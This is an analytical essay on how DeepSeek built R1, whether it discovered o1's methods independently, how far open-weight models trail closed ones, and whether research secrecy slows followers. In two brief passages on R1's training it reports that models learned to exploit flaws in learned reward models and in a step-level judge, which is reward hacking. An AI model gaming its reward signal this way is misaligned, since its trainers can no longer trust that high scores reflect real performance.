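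3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other tasks, and trained the base model on all of them.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, on both reasoning problems and general requests. Learned reward models scored the general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit their flaws.

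The table shows scores after each stage. AlpacaEval uses another model to judge answers to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was already nearly as good at mathematics as the finished R1. The later stages mostly made it pleasant and useful to talk to, using methods that other developers had described in work on human feedback.

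R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 math competition, and o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek took o1's score from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. On AIME 2025, which came out after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 was also a few points behind on graduate-level science questions and further behind on one test of code editing. DeepSeek had roughly caught up with the December 2024 version of o1, but OpenAI had already announced o3.

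### What $294,000 paid for

The *Nature* version gave the cost of this training for the first time. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero cost $202,000, R1 cost $82,000, and generating the training examples cost $10,000.

The total leaves out salaries, experiments, the people who checked the examples, and the base model, whose official training run cost about $5.6 million on the same assumptions. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they became repetitive as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve. It then got promising results from a model with about 30 billion parameters before moving to the full size.

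Two other methods failed. One rewarded each step of a solution, but DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or tell whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit the system that judged the steps. The other was a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search. DeepSeek paid for these attempts before it found the method whose cost it published.

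### The case for independent discovery

Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, wrote soon after R1's release that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew how o1 worked, so he could confirm that the methods were similar, and he had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. But he was judging from DeepSeek's paper and could not see its internal records, so his statement is stronger evidence that the methods were similar than that DeepSeek found them independently.

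DeepSeek's publications support him. GRPO came out before o1, and several of its inventors also worked on R1. The R1 paper credits one of them, Junxiao Song, with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. The failed experiments with step rewards and tree search also suggest that DeepSeek was not working from a detailed account of o1's recipe, although DeepSeek may have run them before o1 came out.

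DeepSeek also applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. The R1 paper's wording could mean either that DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1's launch or only that the base model was older than o1. If DeepSeek ran it before the launch, it already had the central idea before OpenAI announced anything, which could settle much of the question. If only the base model was older, the experiment shows just that the method works on a model that had not been trained on o1's output.

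Other labs had the same idea as DeepSeek. Ai2 published its version, Tülu 3, ten weeks after o1's announcement. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, and its paper, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, describes much the same approach, so neither lab could have learned from the other's finished paper. But both had seen o1 and read much of the same research, including DeepSeekMath, so the similarity does not show that either would have developed the approach without OpenAI.

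### What o1 may have changed

DeepSeekMath, about a hundredth the size of R1, gained five points from reinforcement learning, while R1-Zero gained 62 on a different and harder test. Between the two projects, someone at DeepSeek had to decide that far more of this training was worth paying for.

The o1 announcement was a strong argument for doing so. Its chart showed that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning compute, which small academic experiments could not establish. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who had worked on Ai2's Tülu 3, writes that Ai2 usually trained for hundreds of steps, and its biggest models for only about 50, while R1-Zero trained for thousands.

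Lambert concluded that new methods seldom protect a leader for long, because the knowledge usually spreads, either through a leak or because a proof of concept motivates others. Both may have contributed to R1. He recalled rumours that OpenAI had trained o1 with reinforcement learning without first training it on worked examples, the same approach DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek heard and believed those rumours, they gave it a hint about o1's training that OpenAI never published.

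Knowing that o1 worked would also have helped after the 7- and 16-billion-parameter models failed, because it made a larger base model the obvious thing to try. Otherwise, DeepSeek might have decided that the method was at fault. However, DeepSeek has not said when those failures happened or when it decided to scale up.

The dates are consistent with either account. DeepSeek released R1-Lite preview ten weeks after o1-preview, and by December it had an internal version of R1 good enough to generate training examples for DeepSeek-V3. Ten weeks is a short time to start from nothing, so the project was probably under way by September, though a team with GRPO and a working training system could have changed its priorities in that time. Most likely, o1 led DeepSeek to speed up and enlarge a project it had already begun.

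### Did OpenAI's outputs help?

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded during peer review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, which include text written by AI.

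In its paper, DeepSeek said that some web pages in its data contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It said it had not deliberately added such text in the last part of pretraining.

Those web pages could have contained worked solutions by GPT-4 and similar models, but not o1's reasoning, because the base model's data ended in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. The solutions might have helped the base model guess correct answers more often, and GRPO depends on some guesses being correct. Science News also raised this possibility, but nobody has measured the effect.

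Copying o1 on purpose would have been difficult, because OpenAI hid its full chains of thought from customers. Those chains would have been very valuable as training data. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 800,000 examples it had used for R1, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size that went through over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek made its model's full reasoning visible, and R1's licence allows anyone to train on its outputs.

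Outside experts mostly accepted DeepSeek's denial. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another reviewer, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but thought replications had shown that its training method did not need them. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check directly. The denial also concerns reasoning examples, and does not settle the origin of the DeepSeek-V3 training examples that R1 reused for other tasks.

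### What other groups reproduced

Lambert noted that DeepSeek's January paper did not describe the training problems, the exact size of the rewards or the software for reinforcement learning. Three months after the paper appeared, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, said only that R1-Zero's reasoning data came from "unknown sources". The version later published in *Nature* gave the number and type of problems, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in competitive programming.

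Other groups reproduced the basic result well before that. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems, using a modified GRPO. With the same prompt format, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. The run took 27 hours on eight A100 chips, which a university group could easily afford.

*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes a similar result for questions about images, with a base model of only 2 billion parameters. The version Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions did not reproduce the behaviour as well. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes how another group got a model to correct itself without ever using the phrase "aha moment", so the phrase was apparently incidental.

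These results show that a developer can get large gains from reinforcement learning without o1's chains of thought. They are less informative about how DeepSeek achieved its gains, because the groups could follow DeepSeek's recipe and most used Qwen2.5 models, which may have had a head start. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 60% higher across five tests with no prompt format than with the usual four worked examples. They suspected that Alibaba had mixed questions and answers into its pretraining data, which would mean the model was already partly trained to answer questions.

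By late 2025, GRPO had become the dominant algorithm for this kind of training, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). Sun said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Other developers mostly learned the method from DeepSeek, although OpenAI had shown the result earlier.

### How much was in the base model already?

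Later research casts doubt on how much reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues tested the DeepSeek-V3 base model, before any reinforcement learning, on 500 MATH problems and found that it already wrote phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". Nearly all the base models they tried did the same. R1-Zero wrote such reflections more often, but the answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

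They also found a reason to doubt that longer answers meant better reasoning. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's correction by its length. The wrong answer in the earlier example had an advantage of −0.58, which is −0.0029 per token over 200 tokens but only −0.00029 over 2,000. Training thus penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. When Liu's team removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing longer and scores held up.

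*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models trained with reinforcement learning could solve any problems that their base models could not. It used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem on only 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

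The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every test when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the first-attempt success rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The training seemed to make the model more reliably produce good solutions that were already within its ability, but also lose some of the rarer ones.

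Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 it had solved. Coding tests, where guessing rarely works, showed the same pattern. But Yue and colleagues did not test R1-Zero. The models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether much longer training would change the result.

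Two months later, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replied that pass@k measures the wrong thing. It proposed counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and concluded that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can go beyond its base if the training problems follow a curriculum, usually from easier to harder. Yue and colleagues had attributed the limit to current methods and did not claim it was permanent, so the second reply may be compatible with their findings.

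Independent discovery is more plausible if strong base models could already produce most of the reasoning. Several developers had strong base models by late 2024, and a fairly simple procedure was enough to bring the ability out. A follower mainly had to know that running the procedure for thousands of steps was worthwhile, and o1's training chart was the best public evidence of that.

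## Does withholding research slow followers down?

Outside measurements show no lasting increase in the gap between leaders and followers since 2022, when leading developers began to disclose much less. Estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models roughly two to eight months behind the best closed ones. If followers had relied mainly on leaders' papers, the gap should have grown. But followers also gained compute, trained on leaders' outputs and became more skilled, so secrecy may have slowed them down without widening the gap.

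### How Epoch AI gets four months

Evaluators usually compare open-weight models with closed ones. This roughly compares followers with leaders, because most of the strongest open models come from followers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch AI takes the open model with the highest score so far and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap is the number of days since then. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them on many random resamples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the leading model in at least 5% of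 the resamples.

That rule makes followers' lag look shorter. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). If catching up required a higher score, Kimi would have been at least five months behind. Under the 5% rule, it may count as matching Gemini 3 Pro or a later model. Epoch AI says requiring a higher score would raise its average lag from four months to six.

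The difference in scores, which averaged 8 points, also suggests a longer gap. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Even that may be too low, since leading companies do not always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones.

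Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the gap averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The rise to four months is consistent with secrecy slowing followers down, but it is small. Cottier roughly estimated that the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers had saved other developers about six months, so withholding work of that importance should have widened the gap more, unless something else offset the effect.

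Neither average shows what happened before leaders became secretive, because OpenAI released GPT-4 without publishing its details in March 2023, near the start of the first period. Earlier, Meta released OPT-175B 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, even though it could use the settings OpenAI had published. Publishing research did not guarantee that followers would catch up quickly, at least when few developers were trying to.

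### One model, two months behind or eight

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured a larger gap. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, the model had performed on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI adapted its method from the scoring of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. DeepSeek scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

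The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On a public test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which ones to report. CAISI's figure therefore probably better reflects how the model performs on unfamiliar work, although outsiders cannot check the private tests.

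Other estimates vary in similar ways. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks the gap on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity. CAISI returned to the question in July with its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The latest count, from December, is by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

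| Estimate | Follower's model | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Public and private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Public and private tests | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
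| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Days to reach an earlier frontier score | 93 days |

Changes over time are more informative when a single evaluator measures them. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then shrank to between two and three and a half months. UK AISI also found a narrower gap in cybersecurity than the six to ten months it had measured for earlier models. Neither trend fits the prediction that withholding research slows followers down, since leading developers did not become more open over this period.

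If frontier progress speeds up, followers can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in capability. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Moonshot's model was about six months behind. He noted that this was fewer months than before, but that "the months are denser now".

### Why a steady gap does not settle it

Suppose secrecy added three months to followers' work, while extra compute saved them two months and distillation saved them one. The measured gap between leaders and followers would stay the same, even though secrecy had slowed followers by three months. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require knowing how far behind the same followers would have been if leaders had kept publishing.

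Followers have gained compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained its largest Llama 2 model in 2023 with 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro in 2026 with 9.7 × 10²⁴, about 12 times as much. A follower with more compute can run experiments to rediscover some of the findings that are no longer published.

Distillation may have offset secrecy more directly, because it works even when the leader's methods are unknown. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for penalties on such extraction, and test scores do not show how much of a model's ability came from distillation. But if even part of the claim is right, followers still gained a good deal from leaders' models after the leaders stopped publishing.

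Followers also became better researchers and published work that other followers could use. Moonshot and Mistral could read DeepSeek's papers on attention and expert networks regardless of what OpenAI withheld. OpenAI therefore kept only one set of papers out of a large public literature.

Leaders kept announcing their results even when they withheld their methods. OpenAI, for example, published o1's results but hid most of its method, and DeepSeek roughly matched the model four months later. The evidence since 2022 therefore comes from leaders who hid their methods but advertised their success. To hide its success too, a company would have to delay or forgo the product.

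### How ideas get out without a paper

The simplest way to get an unpublished method is to hire somebody who knows it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that friends had told him ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed almost everyone credited on Google's Gemini paper and offered them senior jobs. New employees can legally bring general skill and judgement, even if they bring no documents. They also remember failed experiments, which papers often leave out.

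Withheld research can also leak through conversation and rumour. Aschenbrenner described researchers discussing their work at parties in San Francisco, and articles and rumours that claimed to describe laboratories' advances in detail. The rumour that OpenAI had trained o1 without first using worked examples fits in one sentence. A rumour may be wrong, but a follower can often test it on a small model with little compute.

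Followers can also learn from released products. Customers can measure how fast a model answers, how much text it can handle and how its price rises with length. OpenAI charged for o1's hidden tokens, so customers could work out how long its reasoning was. These clues seldom identify a method, but they help a follower choose between designs it is already considering.

A follower may also discover the method independently. Moonshot and DeepSeek released similar reasoning models on the same day, and both published sparse attention methods in the same month of 2025. Secrecy does not prevent independent discovery and may make it more common, because developers who cannot read one another's results have to repeat one another's work.

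### What it would take to guard an idea

In July 2026, the research organisation RAND examined these leaks in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which explains why ideas are harder to protect than model weights. Weights are a very large file, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and use a slow connection to delay their theft. An algorithmic insight is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone may be able to pass it on in a few lines of code or a short conversation.

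Withheld ideas can be valuable enough to steal. According to the report, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company with a year of progress that its rival lacked could match the rival's model with about a third of the compute.

RAND identified 44 ways insights can leak, in nine categories. The experts it consulted thought that many of the most feasible ones, for both weak and strong adversaries, exploited people and careless procedures rather than computers. For example, an employee can give away a method in a conference talk without realizing it.

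Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels, each matched to a more capable adversary and each building on the one before:

- Levels 1 and 2 ask for ordinary good practice, such as sound computer security and giving people access only to what they need. Most frontier developers may already do this.
- Level 3 adds formal classification of information, programmes to detect disloyal or careless insiders, separated networks and checks on suppliers.
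- Levels 4 and 5, meant for highly capable states, could require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, meaning that few people know a whole method and few machines hold it. RAND does not estimate the cost of the strictest levels, but expects them to change how a company works, take years of preparation and perhaps need government help. They would also restrict daily research more than equally strict protection of weights would. Because compartmentalisation also keeps ideas from colleagues who could have improved them, a company would lose some of the spillovers within its own staff.

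If security measures slow a leader's research by 10%, the leader loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. Its lead grows only if the same measures slow followers by more than that. RAND does not recommend a level of security, because the right level depends on the insight being protected and on who might want it.

### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy and Liang's against it

Aschenbrenner thought withholding research was clearly worth the tradeoff. He argued that the methods American laboratories would develop in the next few years could help as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, a far larger advantage than the United States gained by restricting chip exports. He thought open models were good in 2024 because everyone had published their research until about two years earlier. He expected closed frontier models to pull well ahead once publication stopped, unless the laboratories'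 secrets leaked.

He accepted that security slows research, and used 10% as an example. A single company might not accept that slowdown if its rivals avoided it, but he thought the country would gain if every company accepted it. He also thought the secrets could be kept, since perhaps only dozens of people need to know the important details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms such as Jane Street protect ideas that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

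One weakness of the comparison with trading firms is that AI companies reveal more to competitors. They let customers, including rivals, query their models, and rivals can learn from their announcements which capabilities to aim for. A trading firm sells its competitors no such product, and they can learn little from its profits about how it made them.

Aschenbrenner's historical example is stronger. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could be used in a reactor. He reluctantly agreed not to publish. The next year, German scientists made a faulty measurement, concluded that graphite would not work, and turned to heavy water. In Aschenbrenner's telling, Fermi's figure would have exposed the error, and the wrong choice doomed the German project. If so, withholding one measurement mattered more than a long head start would have. But it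 mattered only because the Germans made a mistake and didn't catch it, which is harder to count on when many companies are running similar experiments.

Two and a half years later, the evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast is mixed. CAISI found DeepSeek-V4-Pro about level with GPT-5, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that it took roughly a seventh of GPT-5's training compute. This is evidence against closed laboratories keeping a tenfold lead in methods for long, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and DeepSeek had eight more months. Aschenbrenner could reply that the secrets leaked, as he had warned they would. His forecast allows for both a lasting lead and leaks that erase it, so the size of the gap cannot refute it.

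Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, took nearly the opposite view in two interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. In May 2023 he predicted that large companies and start-ups would all have their own language models by the following year, because OpenAI had shown the way and everyone could build on public papers and code. In July 2024 he said that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only temporary protection, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's real protection was its team and the know-how it had built up. He also thought the company lost little by publishing and that doing so helped it attract talented people.

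Liang had reasons to prefer openness, since followers gain when leaders publish and DeepSeek did not then depend on selling access to its models. He also acknowledged that foreign leaders had better methods, and guessed in the 2024 interview that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Needing four times the compute is a serious disadvantage for a company short of chips, even if it lasts only a year.

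The two men disagree mainly about how long a secret lasts, and both could be right about different secrets. A general approach, such as reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, became common knowledge within months. Details of data and training that no product reveals may stay secret much longer, and outsiders would not know if they did.

### Would publishing everything slow the race?

Secrecy may also change how fast leaders choose to go. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom argued that openness about science, code and perhaps capabilities could make the competition closer around the time that advanced AI arrives. A smaller lead would make it riskier for the leader to pause for safety work, because a rival could overtake it. He was more favourable to openness about safety methods and developers' goals, which need not help anyone go faster.

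His argument assumes that arriving first brings a large reward, that some safety measures take time or reduce performance, and that rivals have the means to use what a leader publishes. Whether a lead improves safety also depends on how the leader uses it, since using the extra time to build an even stronger model would make the leader no safer.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches a different result with a mathematical model. Three companies each decide what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. Faster progress brings rewards sooner and improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. But it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three, because safety research has less time to accumulate.

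A company slows down by a month only if the delay reduces the total risk enough. In Gan's model the required reduction is

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future rewards. π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning it. With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, so a racing company will accept a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, H, by at least 0.083. H is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If that probability starts at 75%, cutting H by 0.083 lowers it by only about two percentage points.

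If every company publishes all its findings immediately, a company that does more research advances its rivals as much as itself. It therefore cannot improve its odds, and the second term disappears. The first term shrinks from N·r to r, because each company's research now changes the common risk and the common arrival date in the same proportion. The threshold falls from 0.083 to 0.0025, the same as if the companies had agreed on a common speed to maximise their joint reward.

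In Gan's main scenario, this lengthens from 18 to 69 months the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the companies end up spending only 0.06% of their compute on capability research, which no company is likely to do.

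The direction of the result depends on several assumptions:

- Publication is immediate and complete, and no foreign rivals use it to get ahead.
- Delay makes AI safer because safety research continues. Without that learning, the companies in the model would not slow down at all.
- Companies care about their position at the end and ignore what customers pay them along the way.
- Each company keeps the same share of compute in capability research throughout, and a fixed 5% in safety.

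Arrow considered the shortfall in research harmful to society, but in Gan's model it is beneficial because it gives safety work time to catch up.

Gan and Bostrom disagree partly because they consider different amounts of openness. Bostrom's rivals are closer together, but one of them can still win by arriving first. Gan's model assumes full and instant publication, which makes that impossible. Real publication is delayed and incomplete, which restores part of the reward for speed. With Gan's figures, a four-month lead over two equal rivals raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 40%.

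## How much of catching up do shared ideas explain?

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders since 2022, but the size of the gap does not show why they have kept up. A statistical study from MIT attributes most of the rise in the best models' scores to compute. Better methods and data matter more for reproducing an existing capability cheaply, which is what most followers are trying to do. Nobody has measured how much the leaders' research contributed to those methods and data.

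### Dividing 809 models' scores into four parts

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted a formula to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing. They converted each score y into log-odds, a scale on which 50% becomes 0 and which has no upper or lower limit. The formula is

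ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log C + δ + ν + ε

- log C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 69%.
- δ is the same for every model released in the same period. It stands for progress that developers share.
- ν is the same for every model from one company. It stands for the company's "secret sauce", meaning whatever lets it score higher than others with the same compute.
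- ε is whatever remains, and belongs to the individual model.

Dividing δ, ν or ε by β converts it to compute. For example, δ is 0.692 higher in the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) than in the first (October 2022 to September 2023), and 10^(0.692/0.789) is 7.5. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match an otherwise similar model from the last period.

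Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% is specific to individual models. Shared progress explains only 3% to 10%, depending on which models the sample includes.

### Compute dominates at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They compared the top-scoring model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with that of the last, GPT-4.5. They also compared the first model from a major developer to score 15% with the smallest one to do so. The table divides each change in log-odds into the formula's four parts.

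| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 | 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The extra compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one seen between the two top models. The −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute than OpenAI's other models.

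That penalty may come mostly from an error in the data. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, and the study used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest cluster in Epoch AI's assumed range, 100,000 H100 chips for 165 days, could have performed only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in the usual 16-bit format, even if no chip was ever idle. The middle of the range, with chips running at 35% of their peak speed, gives about 2.7 × 10²⁶. With that figure in the same formula, most of the penalty disappears, and compute accounts for about 2.0 of the 2.5, which is most of the improvement but no longer all of it.

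The second comparison is closer to a typical follower's position. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally. When small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

Some of the 50-fold reduction in compute came from distillation. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining the result to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP figure covers only the retraining, so the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

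### What the company and shared terms contain

The company term includes any lasting advantage that compute does not explain. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, teacher models and engineering skill as examples. So a company that regularly trained on a rival's outputs would seem to have a secret method of its own.

The resulting ranking is a poor guide to who has the best ideas. Nvidia and Microsoft rank highest, at about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, and both have released small models that learned from larger ones. DeepSeek, whose designs several rivals adopted, is only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers. The estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but it is so imprecise that OpenAI could be no more efficient than a small developer. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for differences between companies, major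 developers' models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

The shared term is the average improvement over time that remains after allowing for compute and company. Economists measure productivity in a similar way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. They take the growth that labour and capital cannot explain, called the Solow residual, and attribute it to technology. The shared term includes anything that helped most developers at about the same time, such as papers, public datasets, people changing jobs and access to GPT-4's answers, so it does not isolate the effect of published papers. It leaves out the Transformer and the early scaling laws, because developers were already using them when the first period began.

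The estimate of 7.5 is also fragile. The study's coefficients imply a factor of 7.8 for the middle period, so all the measured progress had happened by June 2024. For the ten major developers alone, they imply a factor of only about 2, which could be due to chance, but for the larger half of those developers' models they imply about 50.

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute these models use when answering. Their main analysis therefore omits R1's match of o1, the best-known recent case of a follower quickly matching a leader. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

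### Two published ideas behind most of the gain

According to the estimate behind RAND's figure of a halving every eight months, better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for particular inventions that could account for a gain that large.

The researchers first changed one feature of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before Transformers. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

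The team then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within their experiments. Extending the trend to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a 352-fold advantage. They estimate another factor of 3.7 for switching from OpenAI's scaling rule to Chinchilla's, and 2.6 for everything else they considered. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold.

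The Transformer, which Google published in 2017, and Chinchilla's rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain therefore came from two papers that anyone could read.

The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. The largest model the team trained had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the result a great deal. The factor of 3.7 assumes that developers had been following OpenAI's rule, which is unclear for many models. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, GPT-3 could have saved only a factor of 1.6 in compute. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small improvements that the team did not test might explain the gap.

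Readers raised another objection in the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay that relies on the study. One listed more than a dozen methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot, including latent attention and GRPO, that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A member of the team replied that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023. The study therefore cannot show how much followers gained from one another's later work.

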